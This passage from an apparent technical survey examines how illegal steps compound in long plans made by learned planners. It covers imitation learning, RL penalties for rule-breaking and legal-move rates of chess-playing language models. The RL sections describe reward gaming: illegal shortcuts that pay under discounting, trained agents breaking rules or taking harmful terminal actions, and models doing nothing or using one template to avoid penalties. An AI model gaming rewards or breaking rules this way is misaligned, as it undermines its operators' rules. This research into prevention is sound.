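Balogh and Jelasity tried joint training partly because a similar method had worked elsewhere. In *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) trained a recurrent network to predict a player's next sensor readings in the game Flappy Bird. Adding a probe for the bird's position, speed and angle improved the predictions about as much as doubling the network's size. In a recurrent network, the hidden state that the probe reads is also an input to the next step, so the network can immediately use a better record of the bird's position. The closest equivalent in a chess transformer would be a probe on a middle layer.

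## How illegal steps add up over a long plan

One illegal step makes a whole plan illegal, so even a low rate of illegal steps adds up over a long plan. In the simplest model, each step is legal with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. A plan of *T* steps is then legal with probability *p*^*T*.

On Zhong and colleagues' random graph, legal moves had a total probability of 0.995 after one-token training and 0.985 after four-token training. The table applies the formula to both figures.

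| Probability of a legal step | Wholly legal, 20 steps | Wholly legal, 50 steps | Longest plan with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 138 steps |
| 0.985 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 45 steps |

The last column is the solution of *p*^*T* = *s* for *T*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*, with *s* = 0.5. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy matter more than they seem to. Improving from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete plans about ten times as long.

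The table illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict how often a real model fails. Both probabilities come from selected test cases. When Zhong and colleagues generated whole routes on other random graphs, four-token training raised the share of routes with an illegal step from 6% to 9%, while the formula would have it nearly triple.

### When illegal steps cluster

The formula underestimates the share of legal plans if most of the risk falls on a few plans. Suppose 0.5% of steps are illegal on average, but 90% of plans carry no risk and the other 10% carry a 5% risk at every step. Then 91% of 50-step plans are entirely legal, compared with 78% if every plan carried the same risk. The share is higher because many of the illegal steps occur in plans that already contain one.

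The taxi model's illegal turns occur mostly late in a ride and far from the goal. Short rides rarely reach those states, so an error rate measured on short rides would underestimate the rate on long ones.

A more general formula lets the risk change from step to step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the probability of getting through *N* steps without failure as

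(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

where the hazard λₜ is the probability that the first failure comes at step *t*, given that none came before. A constant hazard gives the power law again. The chess models that broke down beyond their training length had a hazard that jumped at move 150.

Serval (2026) points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* that success falls with length even when the error rate per step is constant, so a falling success curve doesn't show whether the error rate is rising. The shape of the curve can help show this. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on repetitive tasks, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then dropped faster than any constant error rate would allow.

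### How a legal mistake leads to an illegal move

Training on recorded routes is a form of imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains only on states that the expert visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the errors of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the plan's length.

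Suppose the learner departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Over *T* steps, the chance of at least one departure is at most *T*ε. After the first departure, the learner may be in states unlike any in its training data and may make a mistake at every remaining step. It can make at most *T* mistakes in total, so the expected number is at most *T* × *T*ε = *T*²ε.

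Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which mistakes really do grow this fast. The expected number is

*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

which is about ε*T*²/2 as long as ε*T* is small. One process that fits the formula has outputs with two possible values, each computed from the one before. A mistake then makes every later output wrong until a second mistake flips it back. With ε = 0.005 and *T* = 50, the formula gives 5.4 mistakes, compared with 0.25 if mistakes didn't carry over.

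The quadratic bound limits the number of mistakes in a plan. The chance that a plan contains at least one mistake grows only in proportion to *T*, and for legality that chance is usually what matters. However, ε covers every departure from the expert, including legal ones, which a model's legality score leaves out.

Suppose a taxi model never makes an illegal turn on the expert's routes, but at each step it has a 1% chance of leaving them by a legal turn. After leaving, it never returns, and each further turn has a 10% chance of being illegal. Only 67% of its 50-step plans would be fully legal. Yet the model would score 100% for legality on held-out expert routes, so the power law would predict that all its plans are legal.

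### Training on the model's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the model on the expert's routes.
2. Run the model and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

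The guarantee depends on *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds (roughly in proportion to *uT*), at least one of the trained models has an extra cost of at most about *uT*ε, where ε is now the error on states that the models themselves visited. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to *T*. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again.

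DAgger therefore works better for legal mistakes than for illegal ones. If the taxi makes a wrong but legal turn, the expert, a route-finding program, can compute a new route from wherever the taxi is. If an illegal turn ends the ride, there is no next move for the expert to correct, and if the model instead continues from a place that isn't on the map, no action is correct.

Zhong and colleagues used a fixed version of the same idea. They trained their model on routes with detours and corrections as well as short paths, but the detours and corrections didn't come from the model's own mistakes.

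Later theory is kinder to behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the quadratic growth can be avoided with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss used in next-token prediction. Take an expert that always acts the same way in a given state, and suppose the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's. After *n* complete demonstrations, the learner's shortfall in reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times

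*R* log|Π| / *n*

where *R* is the largest total reward a plan can earn. If a valid plan earns 1 and any other plan earns 0, *R* is 1 and the length of the plan drops out. This requires that the same network acts at every step, because |Π| would otherwise grow with *T*. If every step can earn a reward of 1, *R* equals *T* and the shortfall grows linearly.

The two bounds are compatible because Ross and Bagnell hold the error per step fixed, while Foster, Block and Misra hold the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error per step can shrink as plans get longer.

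A short calculation shows what this loss implies for legality. Add up the model's excess loss over a whole plan, meaning its loss minus the lowest achievable, and average the total over the training plans. The result, *D*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training plans and the model's. Since the training plans are all legal, the model's own sampled plans satisfy

probability of a wholly legal plan ≥ e^(−*D*)

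If *D* is 0.1, at least 90% of sampled plans are legal, whether they have 20 steps or 200. In the taxi example, the excess loss is −log 0.99 per step, so the bound guarantees that at least about 60% of 50-step plans are legal, not far below the true 67%. The loss also counts legal departures, which the legality score misses. But the guarantee covers only starts and goals like those in training, so it doesn't apply to forced detours or unusually distant goals.

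### Mistakes that stay in the text

A language model's mistake changes the position it must plan from, as a wrong turn does for a taxi. The mistake also stays in the text the model continues, and the model may imitate it.

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors add up over many steps, using a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in less than half of its runs.

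To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error couldn't lower the score just by being carried forward.

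With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history rose, and greater size didn't prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also separates the effects of earlier errors and length, and finds that each reduces later accuracy in long written answers.

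Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer didn't become more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

Later results are less reassuring about reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them wrong solutions to the problem they were about to solve and told them to check each one first. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, one wrong solution cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 78% to 43%. Stronger models were affected less. On one set of competition problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%.

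Telling the models that the solution was wrong generally didn't remove the effect, and their new answers still had a structure similar to the wrong solution's. This result may differ from Sinha and colleagues' because the tasks differ. In the running-total task, a model can solve each new turn from the latest total and the new word, whereas a wrong solution to the same problem suggests a way to solve it.

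The effect of self-conditioning on legality depends on which mistakes trigger it. Suppose the illegal rate is 1.5% per step until the first illegal step and 30% afterwards. A 50-step plan then contains 4.9 illegal steps on average, compared with 0.75 if the rate stayed at 1.5%. But 47% of plans are still fully legal, because the extra illegal steps all fall in plans that already contained one. The share of legal plans drops only if mistakes that break no rules also make illegal moves more likely.

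Some evidence suggests that departures of any kind lead to more departures. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues examine repeated runs of 22 language models on tasks that require tools. They report that after one call departed from the usual successful path, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so. Those calls weren't necessarily illegal, so the figure supports only the first half of the argument.

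### When a wrong position corrects itself

Errors can also disappear before they cause a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, and a contaminated run recovers with probability *r* or fails for good with probability *b*. For a taxi model, contamination is a wrong internal position and failure is an illegal turn.

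A contaminated run fails before it recovers with probability *b*/(*b* + *r*). With *q* = 0.03, *b* = 0.05 and no recovery, about 10% of runs last 100 steps. With *r* = 0.25, one in six contaminated runs fails before recovering, and about 60% of all runs last 100 steps. A model that loses track of the position at 3% of steps but usually recovers can therefore do about as well over 100 steps as one that never loses track but makes an illegal move at 0.5% of steps.

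The probability of failure stays low if the wrong position allows mostly the same moves as the true one, as with the harmless errors Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi model. Recovery also requires information about the true position, such as the taxi model's record of earlier positions.

A model can fail to use information that is in its context. Serval had Qwen3-8B process a series of records and number each one. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's earlier lines so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, although it could have recounted the records. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. An environment that reports the current position after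 every move could help a planner in the same way.

Another option is to catch errors before they enter the history. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a language model carried out MD5, a standard algorithm for computing a file's fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers compared repeated answers to each basic operation. This helps only to the extent that errors in the repeated answers are independent. If each answer has an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 0.07% of the time, but if all three always share the same errors, the majority is still wrong 1.5% of the time.

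### What the environment does next

When a model takes an illegal step, the environment can end the episode, reject the step, or let the model carry on. The table shows the consequences of each response for a 50-step plan that would otherwise reach its goal, if each step has a 1.5% chance of being illegal.

| After an illegal step | Plans that succeed |
|---|---|
| The episode ends | 47% |
| The environment rejects the step and allows one retry, which is illegal 1.5% of the time | 99% |
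| The same, but half of all retries are illegal | 69% |
| The same, but every retry repeats the illegal step | 47% |
| The model carries on, and the evaluator checks every step | 47% |
| The model carries on, and the evaluator checks only the final position | up to 100% |

If the episode ends at the first illegal step, only the steps up to that point matter, so a model's ability to recover from illegal steps doesn't help.

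If the environment rejects the step, the position stays legal and the plan can still succeed, but only if the model then does something different. Under greedy decoding, a model given the same input will propose the same illegal step every time. Recording the failed step and an error message changes the input, but it can also prompt the model to repeat the step. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models were given inputs that included a failed tool call and its error message. Under greedy decoding, they repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, which suggests that removing rejected moves from the input may help.

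When mistakes can be undone, a longer run may even succeed more often. *Odysseys* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of a set of hard web tasks within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. The power law doesn't apply here because *T* is the number of steps a plan needs, while 100 and 200 are the most steps the model was allowed to take.

If the model continues after an illegal step, the result depends on whether that step reaches a real node from which it can plan. In Zhong and colleagues' graphs, an illegal "+7" can reach one. If a planner in the example graph jumps from A to D and then continues to Goal, an evaluator who checks only the last node would count the plan as a success.

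After a taxi turns onto a street that doesn't exist, or a chess player moves a piece from an empty square, the resulting position is undefined. The rules then don't determine which moves are legal next, and even a sound model is not guaranteed to propose legal ones, because soundness covers only legal sequences. To score the rest of the plan, the evaluator has to invent a position, as Vafa and colleagues did when they added false streets to their map.

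## Reinforcement learning with and without a penalty for illegal moves

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own plans and a program scores them, so the model can take an illegal shortcut during training and lose its reward. An outcome reward scores only the finished plan, while a process reward scores each step. Wang and colleagues compare the two in their follow-up to *ALPINE*, published at ICLR 2026, using graphs where a program can check every edge.

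### Rewarding only valid paths

Wang and colleagues first train a small transformer on correct paths, then give it pairs of start and target and let it generate the rest. The simplest method, policy gradient, uses the loss

−*R* Σ log *p*(next node)

where the sum runs over the steps of one generated path. *R* is 1 if the whole path is valid and 0 otherwise. Invalid paths therefore drop out, and what remains is the next-token loss on the generated paths that happened to be valid. In effect, the model gets supervised training on its own successes.

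Illegal moves still lose probability, because the probabilities at each position must add up to one. In the example graph, suppose the target is D and the supervised data contained no path from Start to D. The model gives probability 0.6 to an illegal jump straight to D, 0.3 to B, and 0.1 to A, from which D can't be reached. About 30 of 100 attempts go to B. Suppose they all reach D. The derivative of the loss has the same form as in *ALPINE*, except that only valid paths count. For B it is −30 + 0.3 × 30 = −21. For D and A, which no valid path took as its first step, it is +18 and +3. The score for B therefore rises and the other two fall.

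The gain over supervised training comes from exploration, which adds correct paths that the original data lacked. If the model had never tried B, all three derivatives would be zero, and it would have learned nothing from 100 illegal jumps. Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of an invalid path falls toward zero on the training pairs, but only if the model succeeds at least occasionally.

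Outcome rewards can fail when a model succeeds too rarely. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a language model with 1.5 billion parameters received outcome rewards for finding paths in graphs listed in the prompt. It learned the task when the graph's degree and the path length were both 3 or both 5, but not when both were 10. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that process rewards can, in some settings, take a model beyond what it could produce before reinforcement learning.

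### A shrinking set of routes

Policy gradient also reduces the variety of correct paths. Suppose the model has eliminated every wrong move and splits its probability evenly between the two routes from Start to Goal. An update leaves both scores unchanged on average, but in any one batch, one route will come up more often by chance, and training then makes that route more likely to come up again. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected distance from an even split never shrinks.

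Wang and colleagues sampled 100 paths for each pair and counted the different correct ones. This number kept falling after training accuracy had reached 100%, until the model produced only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs then got worse. A forced detour would probably be hard for such a model, but they did not test this.

A common remedy is KL regularisation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions it made before reinforcement learning. The setting λ controls how strong the penalty is. When training settles, the probability of each next node *k* that remains in use is proportional to

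*q*(*k*) × e^(*P*(*k*)/λ)

where *q*(*k*) is the earlier model's probability for *k*, and *P*(*k*) is the chance that the path turns out valid after that choice. For an illegal move, *P* is zero. If the legal alternative always succeeds, the odds of the illegal move against it fall by a factor of e^(1/λ). In the example, the jump to D was twice as likely as the move to B. With λ = 0.1, it would end up about 11,000 times less likely, but with λ = 1 it would still be about three quarters as likely.

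Two equally good routes keep the same relative odds as in the earlier model, whatever the value of λ. In theory, then, a small λ should preserve variety and still make illegal moves very rare. The experimental results roughly match this. Stronger regularisation preserved more routes but lowered training accuracy. In a second set-up, reinforcement learning included some new pairs and left out some familiar ones. Without regularisation, the model learned the new pairs well but forgot some of those left out. With strong regularisation, it learned the new pairs less well. A λ of 0.0001 gave the best balance.

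### What Q-learning needs

Q-learning trains the score of each move to equal the total reward that the move can lead to. The loss for a move to node *k* is

(score of the move − reward for the move − best score available at *k*)²

An outcome reward gives the model 1 for reaching the target by a fully valid path. Wang and colleagues prove that once training converges, all the scores for a given target are equal, except those for moving directly to it, so the scores no longer distinguish good moves from bad ones.

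The scores stop reflecting which nodes are adjacent because the reward arrives too late. The illegal step from A to D receives no reward, so its score must equal the best score at D, which is the same whether the model came from A or from B. The model loses its reward only on the step from D to Goal, which is legal. The proof assumes that the scores depend only on the target and the current node. A model that kept a record of its illegal step could in principle attribute the lost reward to it, but in the experiments accuracy fell to nearly zero on both training and test pairs.

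The process reward gives +1 for reaching the target and −1 for each step along a missing edge, without checking the path as a whole. The scores then converge to Adj(*i*, *k*) + Reach(*t*, *k*) − 1. The table shows how these scores are calculated when the model is at A and the target is Goal.

| Next node | Best continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C | legal step, then legal step to Goal | 1 |
| E | legal step, then illegal jump to Goal | 0 |
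| D | illegal jump, then legal step to Goal | 0 |
| Goal | illegal jump that reaches the target | 0 |
| B | illegal jump, then legal steps through D | 0 |
| F | illegal jump, then another illegal jump | −1 |

These are the additive scores from *ALPINE* with 1 subtracted, but both tables are complete. The reward for reaching the target spreads backward along the edges, so the model learns chains that no single training path contained. Wherever the target is reachable, at least one legal move scores 1, and greedy decoding will choose such a move.

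The model would still not be sound. Suppose a detour takes it to a node that has legal exits but no route to the target. Those exits score 0, and so do illegal jumps to nodes that lead to the target, so the scores don't favor a legal move. A penalty above 1 would break the tie only if the model could also stop with a reward of 0. Otherwise, the best continuation after a legal exit would still include an illegal jump, so raising the penalty would lower the scores of the legal exits too.

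These scores also need to be rescaled before sampling. In the invented 100-node graph from the discussion of *ALPINE*, applying a softmax directly to the converged scores would give the 85 illegal moves a total probability of 74%.

The convergence proof requires that every combination of target, current node and next node keeps occurring in training, including illegal steps. Occasional random moves ensure this if the environment lets the model continue after an illegal step. Continuing is easy in a graph but not in chess, where the next position may be undefined.

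### Random graphs and Blocksworld

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions with one-layer transformers on random 100-node graphs, where each possible edge had a 15% chance of existing. The training data covered about 20% of the reachable pairs, with ten paths per pair. More supervised training on the same paths steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs, while policy gradient training raised it.

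Q-learning with the process reward did about as well as policy gradient on the training pairs and clearly better on new ones. The useful moves from each node ended up with similar scores, so the model kept several routes. Q-learning also worked when all the paths came from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. But it was slower to converge when training included pairs missing from the supervised data. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because many early attempts failed.

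On Blocksworld, policy gradient strengthened the weak weights that supervised training had left for some rare moves, and Q-learning recovered almost the entire adjacency table. The training data contained all pairs of arrangements, so this experiment measures what the model stored rather than how well it generalised.

### How large the penalty has to be

Wang and colleagues count a reward in full however late it arrives. Many systems discount later rewards instead, multiplying them by a factor *g* for each step of delay, and this can make an illegal shortcut profitable. As an illustration, suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 and an illegal step costs *c*. A jump straight to the goal earns 1 − *c*, while a legal path of *L* steps earns *g*^(*L*−1). The jump therefore pays whenever

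*c* < 1 − *g*^(*L*−1)

With *g* = 0.9 and *L* = 10, the legal path has a return of about 0.39, so the jump has a higher return whenever *c* is below about 0.61. The table gives this threshold for other cases.

| Length of the legal path | *g* = 0.9 | *g* = 0.99 | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 50 steps | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0 |

A penalty that works on short training routes can therefore be too small for long ones. The calculation also assumes that the model always completes the legal path. If it succeeds in only 40% of attempts and otherwise gets no reward, the jump has the higher expected reward whenever *c* is below 0.6, even without a discount. So the shortcut may be the better choice early in training, before the model is good at following legal routes.

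If an attempt ends at the first illegal step, the model can't earn the reward for reaching the goal by breaking the rules. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a language model to choose chess moves from a list in the prompt. A move outside the list receives a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. The paper describes a finite penalty as a soft constraint and an infinite one as equivalent to removing the illegal moves. A finite penalty can fail even when the attempt ends. If the penalty is 0.5 and every legal move in a lost position is worth −0.9, an illegal move is the best choice because it scores −0.5.

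### When breaking a rule doesn't affect the result

On graph tasks, the outcome reward already depends on whether moves are legal. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) instead studies rules that a model can break and still succeed, such as a requirement to check a condition before acting. In simulated administration and customer-service tasks, models trained only on success solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for each violation brought violations close to zero without lowering the success rate.

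They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where it carries out tasks by entering real computer commands. The penalty cut harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. The model completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about whether a penalty hinders a capable planner.

Penalties can also provide a training signal when every attempt fails. Li and Shi use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails and only the outcome counts, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. If only some of the attempts broke a rule, a penalty lowers their scores, so the model can learn to favor the legal ones.

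When models were trained with a penalty but no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid violations is to do nothing. Even with both the penalty and the outcome reward, the results were reliable only when Li and Shi also rewarded compliance and supplied a few examples of compliant behaviour.

A penalty matters only if the model still produces the forbidden output during training. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scores of −1 and 0 for invalid diagrams of business processes. The penalty made no difference for a Llama model that rarely produced invalid diagrams after supervised training. Without the penalty, a Qwen model learned to use one simple template for every input.

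In *Agentic-TTT* (2026), a penalty of 0.15 for invalid actions reduced the share of runs that used up their action budget from 21.2% to 13.3%. The paper counts actions as invalid if they are malformed or don't fit the required schema, so they are closer to syntax errors than to illegal shortcuts.

It may also be possible to discourage illegal actions without a program that recognises them. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes penalising the model for any observation it has already seen in the same episode. If every failed action returns the same error message, every failure after the first incurs the penalty, even if a different action caused it. However, a legal move that returns to an earlier position, such as backing out of a dead end, also incurs the penalty.

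### Undoing path compression

Dai and colleagues tested whether further training could repair models that had begun to skip nodes. They used a graph of 1,000 nodes in 10 communities and trained a model on half of the valid paths. Its accuracy fell from 85% after epoch 1 to 75% after epoch 3 and 68% after epoch 6. They then fine-tuned each of these checkpoints on 20% of the paths, which either came from the earlier training data or were new.

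Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to about 0.2. PPO, a form of policy gradient that limits the size of each update, raised it by up to about 0.3, using a reward for edges that exist. Supervised fine-tuning also became unstable, and sometimes made accuracy collapse when it started from the last checkpoint. PPO improved the model at all three checkpoints, and it mattered little whether the paths were new.

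A gain of 0.3 would almost completely fix the model from the last checkpoint. But Dai and colleagues break the results down by hop distance, so the largest gain may apply to only some of the paths. The comparison also favours PPO, because its reward comes from the graph itself, while supervised fine-tuning uses only a sample of paths. Since they count a path as correct if all its edges exist, PPO trains the model on almost exactly what the test measures. A reward based only on whether edges exist would also reward legal steps that don't help reach the destination.

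### Legal moves and best moves in tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train three small language models on tic-tac-toe. One task was to name any legal move, and the other was to name the best one. The prompt gave the board, so the models didn't have to track the position. They answered with one of 18 numbers, nine for each player. Averaged over unfinished positions, a number chosen at random would be a legal move about 20% of the time.

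The table shows the share of correct answers on the legal-move task. The last column shows results when the board is drawn with text characters instead of described in words.

| Model | Before training | After training | After training, drawn board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 11.7% | 100% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 26.8% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% |

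The largest model applies the rule perfectly when the board is described in words but fails on a third of boards that are drawn. The rule is the same, so the model probably has trouble reading the drawn position. Before training, a simple classifier could already determine whose turn it was from the model's hidden states. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning did not add such information but mostly changed how heavily the model relied on it.

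The best-move task was harder, and the largest model reached 71.6% accuracy when trained on it directly. Training it on legal moves first raised its accuracy to 75.6%. For the Llama model, the same change raised accuracy from 10.4% to 27.3%. Learning the rules first seems to help, although the models that did so also had more training in total.

The improvement carried over to whole games, in which an illegal or unreadable move meant a forfeit. The largest model forfeited 121 of 160 games before training and none of 154 afterwards. The reward gave equal weight to legality, correct format and a correct answer, and Nagar and Tan never trained a model with only the legality part removed. Since the best move is always legal, the model could have learned much about legality from the reward for correct answers alone.

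### Rewarding partial progress

Outcome rewards are especially rare for long plans, so Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, also reward plans that are partly right. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on planning problems with solutions of 3 to 16 actions, in eight domains including Blocksworld and parcel delivery, then tested it on problems that need 17 to 32 actions. A plan is executable if the conditions for each action hold when the model takes that action, and valid if the plan also reaches the goal.

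A valid plan gets a reward of 1. For any other plan, the reward is the length of the longest unbroken run of actions it shares with a reference solution, divided by the length of that solution. If the reference is A, B, C, D, E, F, G and the model writes A, B, B, C, E, F, G, the longest shared run is E, F, G, so the reward is 3/7.

This reward doesn't check legality, so a plan with an illegal shortcut can score high. If the reference has 20 actions and the model skips only the second, the plan scores 0.9, even if the third action is impossible without the second. If the model skips only the tenth, the plan scores 0.5. A legal plan that takes a different route and just misses the goal may score almost nothing.

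Nevertheless, reinforcement learning on a tenth of the long problems made more plans legal. The table shows the results for long problems.

| Training | Valid | Executable, but misses the goal | Not executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 34.8% | 7.5% | 57.7% |
| With reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 9.8% | 48.7% |

The share of executable plans that reached the goal barely changed, from 82% to 81%, so the gain in validity on long problems came from fewer illegal steps. Supervised training on the same extra problems raised validity only to 37.7%.

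In two domains absent from training, the effect was the reverse. The share of executable plans rose only from 20.1% to 23.0%, but valid plans rose from none to 12.5%. Huang and colleagues also trained a model without reinforcement learning to write out each action's conditions and effects, using problem descriptions with shuffled sentence order. In the two new domains, all of its plans were executable, but none reached the goal.

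## Illegal moves by general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model doesn't have to learn a game or a map from examples, because the prompt can state the rules and the current position. With that help, the newest models rarely make illegal moves in chess. On a public leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, models play whole games against chess programs and each other. The prompt contains the position in FEN, the standard text notation, along with a drawing of the board and the moves so far. A model gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game.

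The table shows some of the models released in autumn 2026. The setting after each name indicates how much the model reasons in writing before it answers.

| Model | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 61 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 36 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 13 | 99.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 11 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 6 | 100% |
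| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 4 | 98.7% |

Guessing can't explain these rates, because a chess move names two squares, which gives 4,032 possible answers (ignoring pawn promotions), and usually only about 30 are legal. But small error rates add up over a game. If errors were independent, a model whose moves are legal 99.5% of the time would attempt at least one illegal move in 18% of 40-move games, and a model whose moves are legal 98.2% of the time would do so in 52%. The figures for the two Claude models come from very few games and could easily change.

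### Reasoning before the move

Models make more illegal moves when they answer without reasoning first. The table compares the two modes for some slightly older models on the same leaderboard, with the number of games in brackets.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.2% (54) | 100% (22) |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.1% (59) | 99.7% (39) |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% (68) | 99.7% (62) |
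| GPT-5.5 | 93.1% (20) | 97.2% (38) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.1% (30) | 96.2% (17) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.5% (68) | 89.7% (8) |

Beyond that, extra reasoning has mixed effects. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 94.6% at its low setting to 98.3% at its high one, but GPT-5.5 fell from 98.0% at low to 96.8% at its highest setting.

Reasoning isn't necessary for legal play either. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that OpenAI built to continue text, made legal moves 99.6% of the time in 118 games, about as often as Karvonen's specialised chess model. A chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same year made legal moves only 75.6% of the time. This gap is probably due more to how well the prompt lets each model use its chess knowledge than to differences in that knowledge, though the leaderboard can't confirm this.

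### What a list of legal moves changes

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) used a different design to test more than 50 older models. Each model played Black in 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn it could ask to see the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or make a move. It received no record of earlier turns. It lost the game if it gave three invalid replies in a row or used ten exchanges without moving.

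Failures of this kind ended 72% of games for models without special training in reasoning, and 24% for reasoning models. Many of these failures had nothing to do with the rules of chess. For every 1,000 moves, Kolasani and colleagues counted an average of 75 illegal moves and 123 replies that their program couldn't read as one of the three actions, across 76 models. DeepSeek-R1 on its own finished 62% of its games without such a failure. This rose to 100% when a GPT-4.1 model wrote the final reply after reading suggestions from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model.

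Some of the illegal moves came after the model had asked for and received the list of legal moves. A model with that list in its context doesn't need to know the rules or track the position, so a failure to do either can't explain these errors. These cases could help show whether pursuing the goal leads models to propose illegal moves, but the study doesn't describe the moves.

Kolasani and colleagues also removed the option to ask for the list. The score here is the share of points won, with a draw counting as half a win.

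| Setting | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test, list on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| List always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| FEN board, list on request | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN board, no list | 36.7% | 86.7% |

When the researchers took the list away, they also switched to FEN, because the standard board drawing doesn't show whether castling is still allowed. Compared with the other FEN row, o4-mini lost 8 points without the list, which is two and a half games out of 30, and Grok 3 Mini lost 27 points. Without the list, o4-mini appeared to do better than in the standard test, but the board format differed between those two tests. These scores are based on game results, so they don't show how many illegal moves each model made without the list.

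Illegal moves can almost disappear when the prompt always lists the legal moves and the model only has to name one. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) had two open models play the card game Exploding Kittens, giving them the visible game state and the allowed moves as text. Gemma-4-31B named an illegal move 21 times in 135,319 decisions, or about once in 6,400, and Qwen3-30B never did. Both models still played badly, winning only 13.3% and 10.5% of their games against agents trained on the game.

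By contrast, very small models without such a list produce mostly invalid moves. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Ministral model with 3 billion played a newly invented strategy game, and about 98% of their free-text decisions were malformed or illegal (the count combines the two). When the models were restricted to legal moves, they made no invalid ones but played worse than a program that chose among those moves at random. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) reports a rejection rate of 81% for two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each.

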